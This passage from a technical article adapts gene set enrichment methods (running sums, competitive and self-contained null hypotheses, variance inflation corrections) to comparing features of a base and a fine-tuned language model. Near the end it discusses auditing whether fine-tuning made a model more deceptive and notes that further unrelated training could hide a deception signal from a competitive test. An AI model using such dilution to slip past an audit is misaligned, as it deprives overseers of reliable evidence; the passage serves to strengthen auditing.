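It is less certain that diabetes generally lowers the expression of these genes. Subramanian and colleagues cite other studies that support the finding, but *Integration of microRNA changes in vivo identifies novel molecular features* compared 45 people with diabetes and 47 without it and found no difference, even in a subgroup where the healthy people were leaner and fitter than the patients, as in the 2003 study. *Gene Expression in Skeletal Muscle Biopsies from People with Type 2 Diabetes* found no significant change in the set as a whole, although the expression of several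 individual genes was lower. *Pathway level analysis of gene expression using singular value decomposition* reanalyzed the 2003 data with another set statistic and found no pathway that differed between the groups (the lowest p-value was 0.4). The diabetes study therefore shows that a ranking can reveal a pattern that a count misses, but not that the same pattern will appear in other patients.

### The running sum

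GSEA goes down the ranking from the largest increase to the largest decrease and keeps a running sum. The sum goes up at each member of the set and down at each non-member. Let $r_j$ be the change score of the feature at rank *j*, *N* the number of features in the background and *n* the number in the set *S*. After *i* features, the two parts of the sum are

$$P_{\text{hit}}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \le i,\, j \in S} |r_j|^w}{\sum_{j \in S} |r_j|^w}, \qquad P_{\text{miss}}(i) = \frac{\text{number of non-members in the first } i}{N-n}$$

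The enrichment score is the value of $P_{\text{hit}}(i) - P_{\text{miss}}(i)$ farthest from zero. It is positive if members cluster near the top and negative if they cluster near the bottom. The exponent *w* (*p* in Subramanian et al.) sets how much the size of a change matters. With *w* = 0, all members count equally, and with *w* = 1, the usual choice, each counts in proportion to its change score.

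In a ranking of ten features, a set might have three members, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, with scores of 5, 4 and 1. With weighting, each member raises the running sum by its score divided by the members' total of 10, so the increases are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Without weighting, each member raises it by 1/3. Each of the seven non-members lowers it by 1/7, or about 0.14.

| Rank | Change score | In the set? | Running sum, weighted | Running sum, unweighted |
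|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | yes | **0.90** | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | no | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | yes | 0.71 | **0.71** |
| 6 | below 1 | no | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 7 | below 1 | no | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 8 | below 1 | no | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 9 | below 1 | no | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | below 1 | no | 0 | 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.90 with weighting and 0.71 without. The set members at or before a positive peak form the leading edge, which produces the score. Here it contains two features with weighting and all three without. Reading the labels in the leading edge is useful because the score for a theme called "caution" may come from a few features about medical disclaimers.

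Mootha and colleagues used equal steps. Subramanian and colleagues found that equal steps gave high scores to some sets whose members clustered in the middle of the ranking, where genes have hardly changed. In a comparison of male and female cells, a set of immune genes with no clear connection to sex had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted steps. Weighting lowered the p-value from 0.007 to below 0.001 for a set of genes that should differ between the sexes because they escape the silencing of one X chromosome in women.

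The weighted enrichment score can fall when a member of the set moves up the ranking. If the third member in the example moved from rank 5 to rank 4, the score would drop from 0.90 to 0.86, because that member would take a larger share of the set's total weight away from the top two. Small differences between enrichment scores therefore mean little. Multiplying every change score by ten would leave the enrichment score at 0.90, so a fine-tuning that barely altered the model can produce the same score as one that changed it greatly. Reporting the average change alongside the enrichment score would help distinguish these cases.

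### From a score to a finding

GSEA in effect tries every possible cutoff and keeps the most striking result. This would be cheating if the p-value didn't allow for it, but the same search takes place in the shuffled data:

1. Shuffle the labels (such as "diabetic" and "healthy") among the samples, rank the genes again and recompute the enrichment score. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Take the shuffled scores with the same sign as the real one. The p-value is the share of them that are at least as extreme.
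3. Divide the real score, and each shuffled score, by the average shuffled score of the same sign. This gives the normalized enrichment score.
4. Estimate the false discovery rate by comparing the normalized scores of all the real sets with those of all the shuffled ones.

Step 3 is necessary because small sets get high scores by chance. A set with one member scores at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, wherever that member ranks, and about 0.75 on average. With equal steps, a random set of 100 members scores only about 0.09 on average. Subramanian and colleagues left out sets with fewer than 15 members.

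For step 4, suppose 25 feature sets have positive scores, and three of them (12 percent) have a normalized score of 1.8 or more. If 1.5 percent of the positive shuffled scores are that high, the estimated false discovery rate at 1.8 is 1.5/12, or about 13 percent.

Step 1 needs many samples of each kind, but a model comparison often has only one model of each kind, so a researcher has to decide what else to shuffle. Researchers also debate the null hypothesis, because the running sum compares a set with other genes while the shuffling compares the real labels with random ones.

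### Simpler statistics and the problem of sign

A researcher can also summarize a set without a running sum. Caballé-Mestres, Berenguer-Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini (2023), in *Roastgsa*, compare several such statistics. For a set with scores $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the main ones besides the median are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{absolute mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |t_i|$$

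$$\text{maxmean} = \text{the larger of } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(t_i, 0) \text{ and } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(-t_i, 0)$$

Maxmean adds up the increases and the decreases separately, divides both totals by the size of the whole set, and keeps the larger result along with its direction. The statistics can disagree completely, as these invented themes of eight features show:

| Change scores in the theme | Mean | Median | Maxmean | Absolute mean |
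|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at +3, four at −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One at +8, seven at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at +0.8, four at −0.8 (typical noise) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second theme changed far more than the others, but its mean is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. Ackermann and Strimmer (2009), in *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis*, tested the effect of this cancellation using simulated data with 600 genes and 20 samples. The signed mean detected sets with equal numbers of rising and falling genes at most 1 percent of the time. When they squared the scores first, which removes the sign much as absolute values do, the mean detected these sets 70 to 100 percent of the time.

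Ignoring the sign makes other changes harder to see. Without any real change, *t* scores have an average absolute value of about 0.8. For the first theme, an absolute mean of 1 is only slightly above this noise average, while a signed mean of 1 is 2.8 standard errors from zero if the features vary independently. In Ackermann and Strimmer's simulations, squaring the scores reduced the detection rate from about 95 percent to about 40 percent for a set in which half the genes rose independently and the other half did not change.

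These statistics support different claims about a model:

- A positive mean suggests that the theme's features became more active on balance, which fits a claim such as "more caution".
- A positive median means that at least half of the features rose, so the claim doesn't rest on one extreme feature.
- A high maxmean supports the narrower claim that part of the theme moved strongly in one direction.
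- A high absolute mean supports only the claim that the model handles caution differently, and the researcher has to read the features to find out how.

For any of these claims, the statistic also has to be larger than chance would explain, and the model's behavior still has to confirm the claim.

Model features in the same set are likely to move in opposite directions. A set labeled "refusal" may contain one feature for declining a request and another for agreeing to a dangerous one. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse more, the first should rise and the second should fall. These changes may cancel out in the signed mean and hide the effect the researcher was looking for. The best solution is to split such a set in two before computing change scores. Feature splitting and absorption can still leave opposite movements within a set, so it makes sense to compute the absolute mean as well.

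The simple statistics also do well against the running sum. Ackermann and Strimmer compared 261 combinations of methods. With squared scores, the running sum detected fewer truly changed sets than the mean in all eight scenarios. When a set had 20 independent genes that all rose, the running sum detected it 65 percent of the time and the mean 92 percent. GSEA normally ranks signed scores, so this isn't quite the method biologists use. But Caballé-Mestres and colleagues tested the running sum on signed scores and also found it weaker than maxmean, and about five times slower to compute than the absolute mean.

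They also tested the statistics on 16 cancer data sets, using a database's ratings of how relevant each pathway is to each disease. The absolute mean ranked the relevant pathways higher than chance would in nine data sets, while the other statistics did so in only two. One possible reason is that some pathways contain both activating and inhibiting genes. For model features, the mean and the absolute mean are sensible starting points, and the running sum is more useful for showing where a set's members fall in the ranking.

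### Token Set Enrichment Analysis

Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin made early use of GSEA on language models in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), applying it to tokens instead of features. They studied a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a weight, which measures how much the feature directly raises or lowers that token's probability. They ranked the tokens by weight and used a running sum to test whether a set of tokens was concentrated at one end of the ranking.

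The token sets included tokens in capital letters, several verb forms and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. For one feature, the usual summary of its top tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters. The enrichment score indicated capitalized tokens in general, and the texts on which the feature was active supported this. A feature that promotes verbs ending in "-ing" had the highest score. The automatic tagger had also put "Viking" and "String" in the set of these verbs, but the feature did not promote them.

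Other results were misleading. One feature scored high for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but the two sets share many tokens, so this was a single finding. Bloom and Lin concluded that another feature, which seemed to promote boys' names, concerns gender rather than names. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words related to women and was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

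They did not compute p-values or a false discovery rate, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought such rigor was premature. They also noticed that some token sets scored higher than others across features, and without a null distribution it is hard to say how high a score has to be to be meaningful. Their results are best read as a list of features to inspect.

Bloom and Lin also suggested ranking features instead of tokens, since the method needs only a ranking and a set. They thought the obstacle was knowing which groups of features are meaningful, and the lack of a standard catalog of such groups is still a problem. Few researchers, if any, have published such an analysis since. Most model comparisons still use only the top of the list, including Chopra's and those in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Schuster uses a tool called scFeatureLens to link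 features to gene sets, but those sets contain genes rather than features.

### Many weak changes, a few strong ones and ties

Ackermann and Strimmer describe earlier work by Newton and colleagues that compared averages with counts. Averages were better at detecting sets in which many genes changed a little, and counts were better when a few genes changed a lot. The following calculation shows the same for an invented theme of 120 independent features, with a cutoff of 3 for the count:

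| What happened to the theme | Mean *t* score | p-value of the mean | Features past the cutoff | p-value of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 features rose by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.0005 | usually 0 or 1 | 0.28 or higher |
| Three features rose to 6, the rest did not change | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.004 |

A running sum with *w* = 1 would also do poorly on the second row. The 117 unchanged features have small scores from noise, but together they hold most of the set's weight, so the three large changes would raise the sum by only about 0.16. With *w* = 2, those three changes would raise it by about 0.48, though random sets would score higher too. A general shift in tone may look more like the first row, and narrow fine-tuning that adds one behavior may look more like the second.

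Rankings also work badly when most scores are zero, as they often are for sparse features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored 425,984 features by how much they contributed to a model's answer on one version of a prompt compared with another. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores, so more than 92 percent were tied at zero. The researchers chose their top features only from those with nonzero scores. Comparing two models over thousands of prompts would leave fewer zeros, but probably still many.

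Ties make the result depend on how the software orders them. Suppose the background has ten features, three of which form a set. One member of the set has a score of 5, and the other nine features are at zero. With equal steps, the enrichment score is 1.0 if the software lists the set's other two members first among the ties and −0.67 if it lists them last. Weighting gives 1.0, the highest possible score, in either case, but that score comes entirely from one feature.

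A large block of zeros can also make a set look enriched when it isn't. In the earlier example, 4,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 features fired, including all 120 caution features. If fine-tuning moved those 4,000 at random, half up and half down, the first 2,000 places in the ranking would contain about half the caution features (60) but only 12 percent of the features outside the set. With equal steps, the running sum would reach 0.38, while a random set of 120 features from the whole dictionary would typically reach 0.08.

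The remedy, as with a count, is to remove features that could not have changed. For the ties that remain, the researcher can read the running sum only at the end of each tied group. In the ten-feature example with ties, this gives an equal-step score of 0.33 however the tied features are ordered. If most of the remaining features have tied scores, the ranking contains little more information than a yes/no list, and a count with a cutoff chosen in advance is easier to interpret.

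## Choosing what a set is compared with: competitive and self-contained nulls

Counting changed features and computing a running sum both compare a feature set with the features outside it. A researcher could instead ignore the other features and test whether the set changed at all. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data, and biologists have argued since 2005 about which one to use.

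### The two null hypotheses

Tian, Greenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Discovering statistically significant pathways in expression profiling studies*, stated both null hypotheses and labeled them Q1 and Q2. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, discussed them under the names that most biologists now use, competitive and self-contained. Let *S* be a feature set, *Sᶜ* the rest of the background, and π the share of features that truly changed. The two hypotheses are

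$$H_{\text{comp}}:\ \pi(S) \le \pi(S^c), \qquad H_{\text{self}}:\ \pi(S) = 0$$

Both are claims about the features that truly changed. The features that pass a cutoff are only evidence about them.

| Truly changed in the set | Truly changed outside it | Self-contained null | Competitive null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 percent | true | true |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | false | true |
| 20 percent | 5 percent | false | false |

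If the self-contained null is true, the competitive null is also true, because a share of zero can't exceed any other share. Rejecting the competitive null therefore supports a stronger claim than rejecting the self-contained null.

Tian and colleagues worded Q1 more broadly, as the hypothesis that a set's genes show the same pattern of association with the disease as the other genes. This covers the size of the changes as well as their number. They used a set's average *t* score for both tests and varied only the comparison. They randomly reassigned the scores among the genes for Q1, the competitive test, and the diagnoses among the patients for Q2, the self-contained test. In a comparison of healthy muscle with muscle from people with inclusion body myositis, an inflammatory disease, 269 of 926 gene sets were significant on the competitive test and 378 on the self-contained one. They report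 272 and 829 for a related disease, dermatomyositis. The 829 is hard to reconcile with their table, which doesn't mark sets ranked around 800th on the self-contained test as significant.

### The case for self-contained tests

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests. Their most important argument is that a set can lose significance in a competitive test because other genes changed more. They call this a zero-sum game, a phrase they take from earlier critics. Suppose 20 of 100 deception features change in each of two fine-tuned models, and the background has 4,000 features. If 5 percent of the other features change in the first model, the over-representation test gives a p-value below 0.000001. If 20 percent of them change in the second, the p-value is about 0.5.

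A set can also be significant on a competitive test without changing. In the inclusion body myositis data, a set of 153 ribosome genes ranked eighth of 926 sets on the competitive test, with a standardized score of 9.40, but its self-contained score was 0.06. The ribosome genes had not changed on average, and they stood out only because the average gene had. A theme could top a list of changes in a model for the same reason, so its own average change is worth checking before reporting it as a finding.

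Another argument concerns sets with one member, for which a self-contained test is simply the test of that gene. If 30 percent of the background changed, a competitive over-representation test gives a changed gene a p-value of 0.30, however large its change was. A researcher can also apply a self-contained test to the set of all genes to check whether the data contain any effect worth pursuing. A competitive test can't do this because there are no genes left to compare with.

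Goeman and Bühlmann also argue that self-contained tests have more power, meaning that they detect real changes more often. This is true, but the advantage matters less than it seems to because the two kinds of test detect different things. It is easier to establish that something in a set changed than that the set changed more than the rest, and they acknowledge that competitive tests have less power because they test the stronger claim. Their remaining objection is that competitive tests usually treat genes as independent observations, which is a question about the sampling unit.

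Self-contained methods seem to agree with one another more than competitive methods do. In one data set, *Gene set analysis approaches for RNA-seq data* found that four self-contained methods each detected between 202 and 274 gene sets, with 105 in common, while four competitive methods each detected between 113 and 1,447, with 18 in common. This is some evidence that self-contained methods are reliable, though methods that respond to any change will agree when change is widespread.

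### The case for competitive tests

The usual criticism of self-contained tests is that one gene can be enough to reject the null for a whole set. *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* (Poisson, Taylor and Ghosh, 2011) describes a self-contained statistic that sums the squared *t* scores in a set. If one feature in a theme of 20 has a *t* score of 8 and the others show only noise, with squares that average 1, the sum is 64 + 19 = 83. The sum expected by chance is about 20, so the p-value is about one in a billion if the features are independent. The theme's name then implies a broad change that didn't happen. Some self-contained tests are less sensitive to single genes. Mubeen and colleagues note that GlobalTest, a popular one, performs poorly when only a few genes in a set have changed and better when many have changed slightly.

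A more serious problem arises when much of the genome changes. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* compared ten methods on 57 disease data sets. In its 15 cancer data sets from RNA sequencing, 34 to 79 percent of genes differed between tumors and normal tissue. Even at 34 percent, a random set of 11 genes has only a 1 percent chance of containing no changed gene (0.66¹¹ ≈ 0.01), so nearly every self-contained null is false. Two of the self-contained methods often reported every gene set as significant. In a leukemia data set, they reported even random sets of more than 50 genes as significant.

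Those methods were working as designed. When the patients' diagnoses were shuffled, the average false alarm rate was about 5 percent, as it should be. The random sets did contain changed genes, but knowing that was not useful. Goeman and Bühlmann concede this for comparisons of cancer with normal tissue, where they wouldn't expect the self-contained null to hold for any set.

Biologists usually want to know which processes stand out, and competitive tests measure this directly. *Genome-Wide Gene-Set Analysis Approaches in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* defends competitive tests for this reason but warns that they are vulnerable to confounding. In the benchmark, competitive methods also ranked sets known to be linked to the disease higher than self-contained methods did. But several competitive methods often found no significant sets, so their rankings were more useful than their p-values.

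The evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Mubeen and colleagues cite one that showed no clear difference between the two kinds of test in ranking relevant sets, and another in which GlobalTest reported fewer significant sets than the competitive methods. The right null depends on what the researcher wants to know, and a benchmark can't settle that because results like these depend on how many genes changed and how large the sets are.

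### GSEA and restandardization

GSEA is a hybrid because its running sum is competitive but its p-value comes from shuffling sample labels, which simulates a world in which no gene changed, inside the set or outside it. Strictly speaking, a small p-value is therefore evidence that at least one gene changed, not evidence against the competitive null. Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets*, cite a proof that GSEA does test the competitive null under restrictive assumptions, but they agree with Maciejewski's analysis, which found that such hybrids generally don't.

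The mismatch may also reduce statistical power. Tian and colleagues reanalyzed the diabetes data using average *t* scores and found eight gene sets significant at a 5 percent false discovery rate. With a standardized version of the GSEA score, no set was significant even at 10 percent.

Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, deliberately combined the two comparisons. They simulated 50 sets of 20 genes in which a treatment raised ten genes in every set by the same amount. All 50 sets looked significant when compared with shuffled labels, but none did when compared with random sets of genes. They then drew 129 random sets of 25 genes from real data on 15 breast cancer patients. When they compared these sets with shuffled labels, they called 113 of them enriched at a nominal false discovery rate of 10 percent.

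The problem was that the real scores were larger than the shuffled ones across the whole genome. The average absolute score was 1.17 in the real data and 0.82 after shuffling, so even an ordinary set beat its shuffled versions. Restandardization corrects for this by shifting and stretching the shuffled set scores *S\** to match the overall level and spread of the real gene scores:

$$S^{**} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{sd}}{\text{sd}^*}\,(S^* - \text{mean}^*)$$

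The mean and standard deviation without a star come from the real scores of all genes, and those with a star come from the shuffled scores. In the breast cancer data, the means were 1.17 for the real scores and 0.82 for the shuffled scores, and the standard deviations were 0.82 and 0.60. A shuffled set score of 0.94 therefore becomes 1.17 + (0.82/0.60) × (0.94 − 0.82), or about 1.33, and the real set's score has to exceed this higher number. Shuffling preserves the correlations between genes in a set, and rescaling accounts for how much genes changed in general.

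Efron and Tibshirani point out that GSEA already includes a form of this correction, because its running sum depends on the scores of all genes. They also call the method an imperfect compromise. Ackermann and Strimmer object that mixing the two nulls makes the p-value hard to interpret. Restandardization is most useful for deciding which sets stand out, and a restandardized p-value shouldn't be read as evidence that a set did or didn't change.

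### Bounding the share of changed features

Ebrahimpoor and colleagues replace the choice between the two nulls with a single family of hypotheses:

$$H(S, c):\ \pi(S) \le c$$

With *c* = 0, this is the self-contained null. With *c* equal to the share of all features that changed, it is the competitive null, because a set has a higher share of changed features than the features outside it exactly when its share is higher than the overall share. Their method, simultaneous enrichment analysis, calculates a lower bound on the share of changed features in each possible set. With 95 percent confidence, all these bounds are correct at once.

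The method needs only a p-value for each feature, and it works as follows:

1. Use the Simes test for each set. This test rejects the null of no change in a set of *k* features if, for some *i*, the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *iα/k*, where *α* is usually 0.05.
2. Accept a rejection only if the test also rejects for every larger set that contains the set in question. This rule, called closed testing, limits the risk of even one false rejection to *α*.
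3. Find *h*, the size of the largest set for which the null survives.
4. Calculate the smallest number of features in *S* that must have changed:

$$a(S) = \max_{1 \le u \le |S|} \left(1 - u + \#\{i \in S : h\,p_i \le u\,\alpha\}\right)$$

For example, a background might contain 100 features, including a theme of 20 that each have a p-value of 0.002. The other 80 p-values are spread evenly from 0.0125 to 1. No single feature passes the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0005. Here *h* is 83, and *h* × 0.002 = 0.166, which is below *uα* once *u* reaches 4. All 20 features then count, so *a(S)* = 1 − 4 + 20 = 17. This means at least 17 of the 20 features changed, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

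Ebrahimpoor and colleagues tried this on mice with a form of muscular dystrophy. They estimated that 23.5 percent of the 13,985 genes had changed. Of 209 pathways from one database, 169 contained at least one changed gene, but only 11 had a proportion of changed genes significantly above 23.5 percent. The lower bounds on these proportions are more informative than either count. At least 27 percent of the measured genes in the oxidative damage pathway had changed, as had at least 60 percent in a set of macrophage markers (genes typical of a kind of immune cell).

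Because the bounds cover every possible set, a researcher may choose sets and thresholds after seeing the results. A researcher could therefore validly test themes that a language model derived from the changed features, though such themes would still contain many changed features by construction. The method assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related, which is a weaker assumption than the independence most competitive tests require. In simulations with a catalog of 12,252 sets, its power was similar to that of Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test would have an advantage with only 50 themes, because it would correct for only 50 tests.

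### Why zero change is the wrong standard for two models

A disease may leave some genes unaffected, so the self-contained null can be true in biology. It is almost never true for two models with different weights, because fine-tuning usually shifts nearly every activation a little. A feature's average difference would be exactly zero only by coincidence, so a researcher can be nearly certain that the self-contained null is false before collecting any data.

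Whether a test rejects the self-contained null depends mainly on the number of prompts. If a feature's average shift is *d* times the standard deviation of its change across prompts, its *t* score is about *d*√*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. A *d* of 0.1 gives a *t* score of 3 with 900 prompts, and a *d* of 0.01 gives the same score with 90,000. Biologists rarely have 90,000 patients, but running 90,000 prompts is often affordable, and with enough prompts every theme becomes significant.

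The competitive null has the opposite problem if it is defined by the share of changed features. Ebrahimpoor and colleagues point out that every gene outside a set could have a negligible effect. The share of changed genes outside the set would then be 100 percent, no set could exceed it, and the competitive null would be true for every set. This is only a possibility for gene data, but it is the normal case when comparing two models. If "changed" means "not exactly the same", both nulls are useless because the self-contained null is always false and the competitive null is always true.

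One repair is to set a minimum effect size δ and count a feature as changed only if it moved by more than that. The self-contained null becomes

$$H_{\text{self}}^{\delta}:\ |\mu_i| \le \delta \ \text{ for every feature } i \text{ in } S$$

where *μᵢ* is the feature's true average change. The same definition also rescues the competitive null and the bounds of Ebrahimpoor and colleagues, provided that the p-value for each feature tests for a change larger than δ.

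δ has no standard value, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the scores can get almost any answer. A defensible choice would be the smallest change in a feature that noticeably alters the model's responses in steering experiments. δ should also be measured relative to the feature's normal range of activation. A feature that rises by 0.001 on every prompt, with very little variation, has a very large *t* score even though the change is negligible.

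The other repair is to compare the change with that of a control fine-tune, a second model trained on harmless data or with another random seed. If θ is the average change in a theme, the null is

$$H_{\text{self}}^{\text{control}}:\ \theta_S^{\text{fine-tune}} \le \theta_S^{\text{control}}$$

This is still a self-contained null, because it doesn't involve features outside the set, but it now compares the set's change with ordinary change instead of with zero. Using just one control brings back part of the original problem, because two fine-tuned models also differ slightly in almost every feature, so with enough prompts one of them will appear to have changed significantly more. Several controls are needed to learn how much ordinary fine-tunes differ from each other.

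A competitive test can also partly fix the problem, since it compares a set with the other features in the same model. This removes any drift that affects all features equally. But if the fine-tuning really did change everything, the test will remove that shared change too.

### A worked example: shifts of 0.10 and 0.11

Suppose fine-tuning shifts every background feature by 0.10 standard deviations and a theme of 25 features by 0.11. If there are 400 prompts and the features vary independently, the standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05 for one feature and 0.05/√25 = 0.01 for the theme's average.

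The self-contained test compares 0.11 with zero and strongly rejects the null, because the difference is 11 standard errors. The competitive test compares 0.11 with 0.10, a difference of one standard error, and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.16. Both results are correct, because the theme's features did change, but the other features changed by nearly the same amount.

More prompts would eventually make the difference of 0.01 significant as well, if every other feature had shifted by exactly 0.10. Real features will differ. Suppose their true shifts vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average shift of a random set of 25 features then falls between 0.09 and 0.11 about two thirds of the time, however many prompts the researcher runs. The table shows how many standard errors separate the theme from each standard:

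| Prompts | Compared with zero | Compared with features that all shift by 0.10 | Compared with features whose shifts vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the result never exceeds 1.0, which is what a competitive test should show for such an unremarkable theme.

With a minimum effect of 0.20, the self-contained test would no longer reject either. With a control fine-tune, the result would depend on how much the control had shifted the same theme. A shift of 0.10 would leave an excess of 0.01, well within the error. A shift of only 0.02 would leave an excess of 0.09, about six standard errors. That would show that this fine-tuning changed the theme much more than harmless training did, which the competitive test would have missed.

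### From the question to the null

An auditor who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model has become more deceptive needs a self-contained null, with a minimum effect or a control. Changes in the deception features matter to the auditor even if the model's cooking and formatting features changed more. A competitive test could miss the problem, as in the example where 20 percent of all features changed. Developers could also make the deception theme less significant without fixing anything, by training the model further on unrelated material so that more of its other features change.

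The opposite mistake, using a self-contained test to decide which parts of a model to examine first, is less dangerous but wastes the auditor's time. The auditor needs to know what the fine-tuning mainly changed, and a self-contained test against zero might report all 50 themes as significant, which wouldn't help the auditor choose among them.

Running both tests is sensible, but the results should stay separate. Tian and colleagues suggest ordering sets by their average rank on the two tests. That may work for choosing biological processes to study, but in an audit it would lower the rank of a theme that changed substantially alongside many others.

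| Question | Suitable null | Cost of using the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Did deception-related features change at all? | Self-contained: none of them changed by more than δ | A competitive test can miss the change if other features changed as much |
| Did they change more than in ordinary fine-tuning? | Self-contained, with control fine-tunes as the standard | A competitive test removes changes that affect the whole model; a test against zero counts ordinary drift as a finding |
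| What did this fine-tune mainly change? | Competitive: the theme changed no more than the other features | A self-contained test may list nearly every theme |
| How much of the theme changed? | H(S, c), with a lower bound on the share that changed by more than δ | A p-value for either null gives no share, so one strong feature can pass for a broad change |
| Did the fine-tune change the model more than a control did? | Self-contained, applied to all features together | A competitive test is impossible because no features are left for comparison |

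## Choosing what counts as an independent observation

A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated the study, so the researcher has to decide which part of the study would be new. That part is the sampling unit. A biologist could sample new patients or new genes, and someone comparing two models could sample new tokens, prompts, training runs or dictionaries. The conclusion extends only to other units of the same kind. Choosing the wrong unit can make a p-value wrong by orders of magnitude, even if the researcher tests the right null hypothesis.

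### Shuffling genes or shuffling patients

The second half of Goeman and Bühlmann's critique is that an over-representation test treats genes as independent observations. Its p-value therefore refers to repeating the study with new genes and the same patients, which no laboratory would do, whereas a real repeat measures the same genes in new patients. Shuffling the diagnoses among the patients imitates a real repeat. It also keeps each patient's gene values together, which preserves the correlations between genes.

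Their most extreme example is a method whose developers said it could give statistically meaningful results "without any experimental replication". This is true in the urn model. If nearly all the genes in a set have higher expression in one patient than in one healthy person, those two people do differ in that set, but the next pair may not. Most model comparisons have the same limitation because they compare one base model with one fine-tuned model.

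Shuffling patients also has drawbacks. It requires enough patients, and it tests the hypothesis that no gene changed at all, which may not be the hypothesis of interest. Wu and Smyth (2012) object to it for both reasons, and their alternative appears below.

### How correlation creates false positives

Bioconductor's *gene set correlations* illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose a gene's expression happens to be higher in the patients than in the healthy people, although the disease has no effect on it. Genes whose expression rises and falls with it will probably be higher in the patients too. A set of such genes then seems to provide many separate pieces of evidence, although they all reflect the same chance difference.

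Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 20 people with 10,000 genes in sets of 100, and no real differences. They counted the genes with p-values below 0.05 and ran the usual over-representation test on every set:

| Correlation between genes in a set | False positives at a cutoff of 0.05 | False positives at a cutoff of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 0.2 | 3.8 percent | 0.13 percent |
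| 0.3 | 5.8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 0.5 | 12 percent | 4.9 percent |

The error is worst at the strict cutoffs needed to correct for multiple testing. At a correlation of 0.5, a result that should occur once in a thousand sets occurs about once in twenty.

In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) repeated this with real data. They took 202 public data sets, shuffled the sample labels 10,000 times in each, and tested the gene sets after every shuffle. With a Bonferroni correction, at most 5 percent of the shuffles should have produced a significant set. The rate was often above 50 percent and sometimes above 80 percent. When they calculated the p-values by shuffling whole samples instead, the false positive rate was correct.

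They also found that the same gene sets tend to be highly correlated in study after study. The sets that were often significant in shuffled data were often significant in the real data too. Two studies can therefore report the same gene set because of the same error, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Model diffing has the same risk if several teams use the same dictionary and feature sets.

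### The variance inflation factor

Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, showed that tests based on a set's average are even more sensitive to correlation between genes. In their simulation of a 100-gene set with a correlation of only 0.05, four existing tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent gave false positives 37 to 42 percent of the time. Their method, CAMERA, still compares the set with genes outside it but corrects for the correlation.

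The correction follows from the variance of an average. If *m* scores each have a variance of 1 and their mean pairwise correlation is ρ̄, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left(m + m(m-1)\bar\rho\right) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{VIF}, \qquad \mathrm{VIF} = 1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$$

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 for independent scores. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the full test statistic:

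$$T = \frac{\delta}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{\mathrm{VIF}}{m} + \dfrac{1}{N-m}}}$$

Here δ is the difference between the set's average score and the average outside it, *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and *N* is the size of the background. Since *N* is usually much larger than *m*, the correction amounts to dividing an ordinary *z* score by the square root of the VIF.

For the caution set of 120 features, a mean correlation of 0.05 gives a VIF of 1 + 119 × 0.05 = 6.95. A *z* of 3.0 then shrinks to about 1.1:

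| Mean correlation | VIF | Corrected *z* | One-sided p-value | Equivalent number of independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.001 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 6.95 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 12.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 0.27 | 33.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 4 |

The last column is *m* divided by the VIF. It cannot exceed 1/ρ̄, so a theme with a mean correlation of 0.05 counts as at most 20 independent features, however many it contains. Caballé-Mestres and colleagues use a similar quantity, the effective signature size. The correlations of 0.10 and 0.27 in the table come from two standard gene sets in their study.

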